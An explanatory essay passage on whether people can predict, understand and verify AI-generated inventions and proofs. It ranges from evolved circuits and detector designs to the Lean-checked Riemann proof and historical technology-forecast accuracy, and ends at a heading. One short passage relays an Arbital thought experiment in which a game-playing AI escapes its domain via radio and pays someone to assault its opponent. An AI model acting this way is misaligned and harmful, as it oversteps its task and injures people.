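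The results of invention are harder to predict than the comparison with chess can make them seem. A strong chess program has a long record of winning the same game, while an AI inventor may be attempting something nobody has done before. The better battery might be impossible or too expensive to make. Confidence in the result therefore requires evidence that the goal is achievable as well as that the inventor is good.

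An invention also has effects besides its intended one. Around 1930 manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the older refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. CFCs worked well, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Someone who knew only that engineers wanted a safer refrigerator could have predicted that it would keep food cold without poisoning anyone. To predict the damage to the ozone layer, they would also have had to know which chemical the engineers would pick and how it behaves in the upper atmosphere.

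### Is there a proof that AI is unpredictable?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn this uncertainty into a formal result. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof works by contradiction:

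1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Step 3 does not follow if the person has a machine to help. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves by running the copy, without being any good at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by limiting the claim to people without machine aid, and to domains too complicated for perfect play. Doing Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which a reader raised as an objection, would take too long in practice. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a person would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes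 of its search.

A copy of an AI inventor could reveal a design before anyone built it. This would give people some warning, but they would not learn from it why the design works or what else it might do.

Even without this gap, the proof would establish very little. If nobody can predict every decision, it follows only that people will get at least one wrong. An amateur could predict 39 of a program's 40 moves and lose the game because of the other one. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can do better than random guessing. At most, his proof rules out predicting every decision, which leaves at least three kinds of prediction open. In a game against Kasparov, an amateur can predict:

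- **Some decisions.** Kasparov will not make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him on the next turn.
- **Their effects.** Kasparov will win.
- **Their limits.** None of his bishops will ever leave the colour of square it started on.

Yampolskiy's survey of earlier work includes predictions of effects on a much larger scale. For example, he quotes Bostrom, who predicted in a reply to Vinge that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom may be wrong, but the proof is no reason to think so.

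The proof also does not show that predictions get worse as capability rises. People cannot predict every move of a beginner either, because they would have to predict the beginner's mistakes. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. This comes closer to supporting the claim that more capable inventors are harder to predict, but he does not derive it from the proof or test it.

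He also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Alfonseca and colleagues used this theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers need to understand only the program they are building, not every possible program. For example, a program that displays "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. CSER adds that a complex AI system may still be very hard to predict in practice.

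In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind ask the more useful question of how much an observer who has watched an AI system in one setting can predict about its behaviour in a new one. They assume that the system has learned the effects of its decisions in the original setting and always chooses what it expects to work best. They call a system strongly predictable if the observer can identify its decision in the new setting, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one option.

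In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how both affect ordinary patients. Doctors then use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two internal models that fit all observations so far. Under one model, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

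This uncertainty arises in a choice between two treatments, so it doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. In other cases, the researchers' formula does rule out some decisions because the system is competent. An observer can be confident that a competent system will avoid options that would be worse under every model that fits its past behaviour, while an incompetent one might choose them.

### Tic-tac-toe and the physical world

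How much a capable agent can surprise people depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and a child can learn to force a draw every time. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child, because people can already play such a small game perfectly.

A stronger chess player can find something new, but the domain is still closed, so an amateur who has no idea which move is best can list every legal one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a top chess program plays moves no human could predict, but will not generally do anything except play chess. General AI systems learn many different tasks from their training data, so people have a much wider range of behaviour to predict.

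Nobody has a complete list of the options open to an inventor, who can use any material and any physical effect, including effects that people have not discovered yet. A forecaster therefore cannot give each option an equal probability. Only some parts of the physical world are well understood. For example, chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold.

An agent stays predictable in a small domain only while it has no way to act outside that domain. Even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a computer in the physical world. In a deliberately absurd example on Arbital, an agent playing tic-tac-toe uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent.

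People can partly control how surprising an invention will be by choosing what the inventor may change. For example, AlphaEvolve's formula for Google's data centres had to be code. Biologists searching for a new protein would find it almost impossible to guess the winner, but they would know it would be a protein. If a company asks for any way to cool a building, the answer might rely on an effect nobody there has heard of. Narrowing the request makes the result easier to foresee, but it may exclude the best design.

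### What chaos makes unpredictable for everyone

Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that some things are impossible for any intelligence to predict in detail. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts stop working after a certain time. For example, simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's past weather.

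Heninger (2023) shows how quickly this can happen in a simplified game of pinball, where a ball bounces between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the disks are a distance L of 5 cm apart. A ball that is slightly off course hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, which sends it further off course. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = 5, so after N bounces the error is at least 5^N times its original size.

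If the original error is about the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from removing the original error, because measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

Better measurement helps only a little. A person who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more. A superintelligence could reach this limit sooner than people could, but could not get past it.

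The research group AI Impacts, which published both pieces, uses the argument against stories in which a superintelligent AI plans a disaster that begins with a tiny change. For example, the AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that nobody else could follow. The group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such plans ridiculous, because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic.

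Critics reply that an agent can often avoid chaos or control it. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if vibrated fast enough. The post adds that the simplest form of the argument from chaos would also show that people cannot plan, since they live in the same chaotic world. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a superintelligence could be far from omniscient and still far more capable than people.

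These replies are convincing when applied to invention. A useful machine usually has to behave reliably, so its designer has good reason to avoid chaotic processes anyway. Where that is impossible, the designer can often rely on averages. For example, air flows chaotically around parts of an aircraft, but engineers mostly need to know the average lift.

The chaos argument does little to help people foresee AI's inventions, because chaos limits their predictions as much as the AI's. The main sources of surprise also remain even when an invention doesn't involve predicting chaos. People can build an air conditioner without predicting a chaotic system, but a sketch of one would still have baffled people in the 11th century. The argument does give people a reason to doubt any design that depends on an exact long-range forecast of a chaotic system. They can expect a successful design to avoid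 chaos, average over it or keep correcting for it.

Chaos also limits how much AI systems can help people foresee the effects of an invention. Those effects may depend on the weather, markets or how particular people react, all of which may be partly chaotic. Much would remain predictable, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable "clearly false". An AI system might be able to predict how often storms will damage a new kind of wind turbine, but not the date of the first damaging storm.

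The system may also be unable to tell where its own forecasts stop being reliable. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead it can predict. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but an agent may still succeed in particular cases. An engineer can often estimate the limit for a well-studied system such as the weather by comparing old forecasts with what happened. A new invention has no such record, so people would have less evidence for deciding how far to trust an AI system's forecast of its effects.

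## Have AI designs already surprised experts, and could people check them?

Automated searches have surprised experts since at least the 1990s, long before language models existed. People have usually found it easier to check that the resulting designs work than to explain why, though there are important exceptions. It helps to ask three separate questions about each design:

- Could experts have predicted it?
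- Can they understand it now that they have seen it?
- Can they check that it works?

Experts' abilities to predict, understand and check a design often differ. They may fail to predict a design but understand it within a week, and they may be able to check in a day a design that nobody understands.

### An evolved circuit from 1996

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer evolve an electronic circuit without the rules that engineers normally follow. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits, and he limited the search to 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Configuring those cells took 1,800 bits, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10⁵⁴².

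The method was an early generate-and-test loop. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and measured how clearly the output told them apart. It then bred the next 50 strings from the best ones, with some random changes. After several thousand generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

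Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock, a regular pulse for timing the tones, but this one had none. Each cell reacted within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones, so it was hard to see how a few cells could measure anything so slow.

Thompson then held the cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Fewer than 40 of the 100 did. A handful of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he disabled them. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or weak electromagnetic coupling, which designers of digital circuits try hard to suppress. Because the computer scored each design on a real chip, any physical effect that raised the score could survive, including those that no engineer would have used on purpose.

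Anyone could easily check the circuit by playing the tones and measuring the output, but the result applied only to that part of that chip. The same design did worse in another corner until Thompson let it evolve further, and it was reliable only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. Thompson had to test the circuit to find which conditions would make it fail, whereas an engineer who understands a circuit can work them out. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of how the circuit handled timing.

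Like the crude programs that draw lopsided parts, Thompson's program surprised experts while knowing nothing about their subject.

### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, produced by events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure them by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves along two arms 4 km long and recombining them. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which changes the recombined light. People designed the layout of these detectors and sometimes used computers to fine-tune the numbers. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari let a program search for the layout as well.

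Years earlier, when Mario Krenn's team was stuck on a quantum experiment, he left an algorithm searching overnight and came back to a working arrangement that seemed counterintuitive, according to Leong (2026) in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*.

A detector with only ten mirrors and beam splitters has more than 100 million possible layouts. A program can't easily search them in small steps, because a detector either has a certain mirror or doesn't. The physicists got around this with a grid of cells, each made of a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so a program can change the layout gradually by adjusting how much each mirror reflects. A five-by-five grid has up to 463 adjustable numbers.

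The search program, Urania, kept a pool of thousands of candidates and improved 1,000 of them at a time. It picked good candidates more often than bad ones, and it tried removing parts that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor. Progress came in jumps, with long periods of almost no improvement before Urania found a new strategy.

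The evaluator, a standard simulation program, scored each candidate at 100 frequencies, because with fewer, Urania produced useless detectors sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested. Krenn and colleagues also subtracted points for laser beams strong enough to damage the equipment.

For comparison, they used Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, and tuned more than 50 of its settings separately for each purpose, so a design could beat it only by having a better layout. More than 50 designs did. The best design for studying the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could detect events 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 4.1³ times the volume of space and should observe about 69 times as many events. The best design for observing exploding stars would detect 3.8 times as many as Voyager.

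The physicists could not have predicted these layouts, but they came to understand several of the best ones. They simplified three in detail:

- The general-purpose design feeds two 36-watt lasers into the arms from the side, where Voyager sends one 152-watt laser through a central beam splitter. It resembles a known type of instrument, and one of its methods for reducing noise is close to a scheme that physicists had already proposed.
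- The design for exploding stars uses mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, which the light itself pushes around. This amplifies the signal about a thousand times while adding little noise. The physicists recognised it as a new and more general form of an effect they knew.
- The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive. To get a version simple enough to explain, they accepted half the sensitivity.

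They put the full collection in a public "zoo", where other physicists can look for more ideas.

Checking these designs is harder. The main search had left out thermal noise from the random jiggling of atoms in the mirror coatings, and the simplified designs turned out to have far too much of it. The team had to optimise them again with longer distances between the mirrors, and the general-purpose design still needs better coatings to reach its full potential. All the evidence comes from simulation, and a full-size test would require building a detector or rebuilding part of one. Explanation of these designs has progressed further than testing, whereas Thompson had a working circuit and no explanation for it.

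### Radio chips that look random

A radio chip contains small metal patterns that guide, filter and combine signals. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, described a different method in *Nature Communications*. They divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty, so the search could in principle cover almost any flat shape.

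Engineers usually test a pattern by simulating how electromagnetic waves move through it, which is too slow for a large search. The team trained a neural network on many simulated examples to predict the simulation's result almost at once. A search algorithm then used these predictions to look for patterns with the properties an engineer had asked for. The search took minutes, compared with days or weeks of skilled work. The team used the resulting patterns in amplifiers that work over an unusually wide range of frequencies.

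The winning patterns look almost random. Sengupta said people cannot really understand these patterns, although they can work better than conventional ones. He warned that the method sometimes produces faulty designs, which human engineers have to correct. He said the next aim was to design more complicated systems.

This lack of understanding differs from Thompson's. The physics is well understood. The equations for electromagnetic waves are more than 150 years old, and any engineer can simulate the finished pattern. But engineers have no simple account of what each part does, and there may not be one if the performance depends on hundreds of squares acting together. This matters less in practice than it did for Thompson, because the simulation can also show how the pattern will behave under other conditions, and a manufacturer can measure a sample.

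### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are discoveries rather than inventions, but they are the best test of whether people can check what they do not understand. A computer can check whether a proof is valid if somebody writes it in a suitable language. The most popular such language is Lean, which the Gemini 4 teams used for their proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, traces Lean to a 2013 Microsoft project for proving that programs are correct.

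A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why having one computer check another's work isn't circular. A language model works by statistics and can make things up, but a kernel follows fixed rules of logic. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

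Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia wrote its answers to Erdős's problems in prose, so mathematicians had to find the few useful ones among hundreds. In 2026 the company reported on a later system that combines language models with Lean, which rejects invalid proofs, so nobody had to sort them out. The system solved nine open Erdős problems, including two that had been unsolved for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

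In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, which a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Sources disagree on the number of new results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives 377. Mathematicians have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs by reading the arguments themselves, and a company can now produce such manuscripts much faster than specialists can read them.

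### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest gap so far between checking and understanding appeared in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every second, day and night, would take a person more than six months.

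The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran it through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false result. People still had to confirm that the code proved the right statement, because the checkers can't test whether a formal definition matches what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". This was manageable because specialists had already reviewed the definition in Mathlib. With Lean, people in effect had to trust only a short definition and a few small programs, rather than millions of lines.

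Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but they had not predicted when it would be proved. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further problem on the same list of famous problems would be solved by the end of the year.

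They did not predict the method either. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge, who expected one step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of about a thousand. Alpöge had chosen the general approach, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

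He does not yet understand all the arguments himself. He first said that a version in ordinary language would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival manuscript without AI. Specialists can read its more than 900 pages, but by his own account the argument is unfinished and still has problems. Mathematicians may need months to decide whether it works, while they have already checked the other proof, which nobody could read.

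People can come to understand an AI's proof better after it is published. One of OpenAI's October papers, on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, was 49 pages long. Superinteressante reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said he had reduced the argument to half a page. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, shortened the full proof to a six-page note on 2 December. The article is not a strong source, because it repeats the 250,000-page joke as fact. But a shorter proof would not be surprising, because Alpöge himself expected others to simplify the argument greatly.

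Some philosophers think a proof should not count until people understand it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and learn from. Their objection is strong in mathematics, where people often value a proof more for its new methods than for its answer. It matters less for a battery, which is useful if it works, though engineers who understand a battery can improve it and better predict when it might catch fire.

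### Physics without a complete check

Some results in theoretical physics are close enough to mathematics for people to check by hand. In early 2026 four physicists asked OpenAI's models about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. They had chosen a problem they had been unable to solve, and did not expect a breakthrough. One model proposed an answer and another spent 12 hours proving it. The physicists were able to follow the solution, and took a week to go through it and check the calculations by hand, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

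A more difficult case is a 123-page paper on how to simulate certain particles on a grid, published in October by Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist then visiting OpenAI. Craig had apparently never published on the subject before. GPT-6 Astra led the proof and carried out some checks in Lean. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, describes the paper as more readable than OpenAI's mathematics release because Craig put far more work into the writing.

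Woit was much harsher about the paper that followed in November. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University and OpenAI proposes a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century. He spent months on the calculations with GPT-6 Astra. Standard methods give infinite answers when physicists try to treat gravity as a quantum force. Chandrasekaran takes a region of empty space bounded by the paths of light rays and solves part of Einstein's theory there classically before applying quantum mechanics. He reports that a calculation that normally gives infinity then gives a finite number, and that he also recovers a well-known formula for the entropy of black holes.

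Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects reactions to the paper. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity, and he used Claude to find about a dozen problems in it. Woit called it a publicity stunt. Physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that the work in it would have taken years before AI.

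Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the paper itself has gaps. The paper covers only gravity without matter, one important step rests on an argument described in a footnote as heuristic, and it makes no prediction that anyone can currently measure. Oppenheim defends a rival theory, Xataka adds, so he is not a neutral judge, but that does not make his objections wrong.

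If someone wrote the disputed argument out in full, Lean could confirm that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) compares the situation with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. Until a theory of quantum gravity makes a testable prediction, physicists have to judge it by argument, and they disagree. Chandrasekaran said that beyond what formal tools can check, it takes human judgement to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

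Inventions usually fall between the two cases. A new device comes with no proof that it works, but engineers can test it on a bench, which they can't do with a theory of quantum gravity.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine has learned

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished him and the commentators. Players still discuss it as "Move 37". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that Alpöge and Claude's proof may be the equivalent for mathematics. People took some time to understand Move 37, and a later experiment tested whether they could learn such things more systematically.

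Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. They looked for concepts, which they defined as units of knowledge that help with a task. The method had four steps:

1. **Find a concept.** AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers, a vector *v*, that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. Many vectors can do this, so they took the one with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This favours simple patterns with most entries at zero.
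2. **Check that it is new.** They compared how the network represents its own games with how it represents human games, and kept only patterns with information that the human games lacked.
3. **Check that it can be taught.** They used example positions to train another AI system that did not know the concept, and kept the concept if that system's play improved.
4. **Teach people.** They turned the concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

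The four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All of them found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had the first time. In one position, most strong players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. The players' comments suggested that they understood such plans and didn't just memorise moves.

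Four players are a very small sample, and comparing scores before and after the lesson cannot fully separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of practice. The researchers had also removed hard-to-teach concepts beforehand. The result is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but it does not show how many.

Schut and colleagues also point out that a program can be superhuman through computing power alone. If a move is strong only because of one long sequence of replies, there may be no general principle to learn. There may be none to learn from the Princeton chips either. The detectors were easier to explain because the physicists could remove parts until a few recognisable mechanisms remained.

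### Could AI research become "alien science"?

Stanisław Jastrzebski, who led the TEMPO project at Molecule.one, thinks AI systems able to repeat thousands of research cycles by themselves could eventually produce "alien science", with entirely new approaches to scientific questions, Сизов reports. In his view, the company is building something "completely inhuman" rather than copying the human process of discovery, and it need not compete with people.

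This is a conjecture, but it has a plausible mechanism. People start a project by reading others' work and choosing a question their colleagues will find interesting. An AI system that ran thousands of cycles would increasingly build on its own results. Small differences in what it chose to test could accumulate, much as thousands of generations of small changes led Thompson's program to a circuit that no engineer would have drawn.

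The main argument against the conjecture is that language models learn from human writing, and so far their work reflects this. The new proof of the Riemann hypothesis derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. Claude at first tended to use familiar approaches when it designed quantum circuits. When an AI system from the company Harmonic solved an Erdős problem in 2025, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, said the solution was fairly easy and might have been in the training data, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025). The physicist Hontas Farmer similarly objected that the quantum gravity paper overlaps with published ideas.

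The strangest designs in this field mostly came from systems that had not been trained on any text. Thompson's program and Urania started from random settings, and AlphaZero learned from its own games. Their scores depended on a chip, a simulation or the rules of a game, not on what people had done before. Companies now also train language models on whether their attempts succeed, which could gradually move the models away from human habits. Claude's chain of √X steps suggests that a model can start from a human method and develop it in a way that its human partner did not expect.

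Thousands of cycles also take time. In the first round of Molecule.one's project with Gemini, planning, running and analysing the experiments took about eight days. A thousand such rounds, one after another, would take almost 22 years. Running them at the same time would be quicker, but then no round could use the results of earlier ones. If alien science appears, it will probably come first in mathematics and software, where a cycle can take seconds, and much later in chemistry.

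## How well can people foresee new technology?

People have foreseen new technology moderately well twenty or thirty years ahead, mainly where they had a steady trend to follow. In most studies of old forecasts, between a third and three quarters came true, and forecasts about computers and communication did best. But these studies cover only technologies that somebody forecast, so they cannot show how many important ones nobody saw coming.

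### How many past forecasts came true?

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright reported how eight people with experience of science and industry rated each forecast. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left them wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% met that standard, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

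The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers everywhere and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

Military forecasters seem to have done better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts of what armies would have by 2020. These came from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, each judging only those in fields they knew. A forecast scored 1 if the predicted system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76.

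Both studies covered people who took forecasting seriously. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful non-specialists forecast. He asked the company Arb Research to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science-fiction writers famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Arb used only their non-fiction and searched about a third of it. The table gives results from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" predictions are those that went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

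| Writer | All predictions | Only what technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and photographs and to read from books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

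### Which technologies were easier to foresee?

Forecasts about information technology have been much more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. Albright sorted the 1967 list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. Among the military forecasts, those about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference.

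Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Anyone who expected this to continue could list things that were possible but too expensive and predict that they would become common. There was no such trend for human hibernation, because it depended on biological facts that nobody knew.

The economist John Kay drew a different lesson from the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argued that the Hudson Institute expected too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a prediction that business computers will be widespread counts as correct even if computers become far cheaper than expected. Kay also noticed that some of the failures had little to do with technology. For example, automated grocery stores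 were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

The effects of a technology are harder to foresee than the technology itself. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology. The science-fiction writers fit this pattern, because all three did better when they kept to what technology could do and left out the economy and culture. Wise also found that technical experts were at most slightly better at predicting than non-experts.

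### How far can these scores be trusted?

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were, since anyone can score 100% with easy ones, such as that cars will still have wheels. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were, so there is nothing to compare Kahn and Wiener's 45% with. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, but admits these are personal judgements. He also uses the results to defend his view that forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention.

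How strictly predictions are scored can change the hit rate a lot. The futurist Andy Hines scored Kahn and Wiener's list himself and judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses as hits would raise the rate to almost three quarters. Arb's percentages leave out ambiguous predictions, and counting those as failures would lower Asimov's 44% to 35%. In a small test reported in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model rescore one of Asimov's articles. The model agreed with Arb's scorers on seven of the ten predictions that both had identified.

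Kott and Perconti made several choices that probably raised their average. They excluded forecasts too vague to check, gave partial credit, and required a technology to arrive by 2020 rather than at a particular time. They cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38% for shorter periods. Fye and colleagues used a stricter test, which allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a technology expected in 20 years had to arrive between years 14 and 26. The two studies used different forecasts, but the stricter test may explain much of the gap between this 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%.

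On the other hand, some of the military forecasts contradicted each other, so they could not all be right, and this lowered the average. For example, one author said that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another expected one on an aircraft.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, though this may not mean they expected that share to come true. Muehlhauser works out their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. Forecasts that are right half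 the time can still help people plan, but only if the planners know how reliable the forecasts are.

Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence and concluded, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, that it is hard to learn much from past forecasts, partly because many were too imprecise to check. The records are good evidence that long-range foresight is possible, but its exact accuracy is hard to judge from them.

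### What about the technologies nobody forecast?

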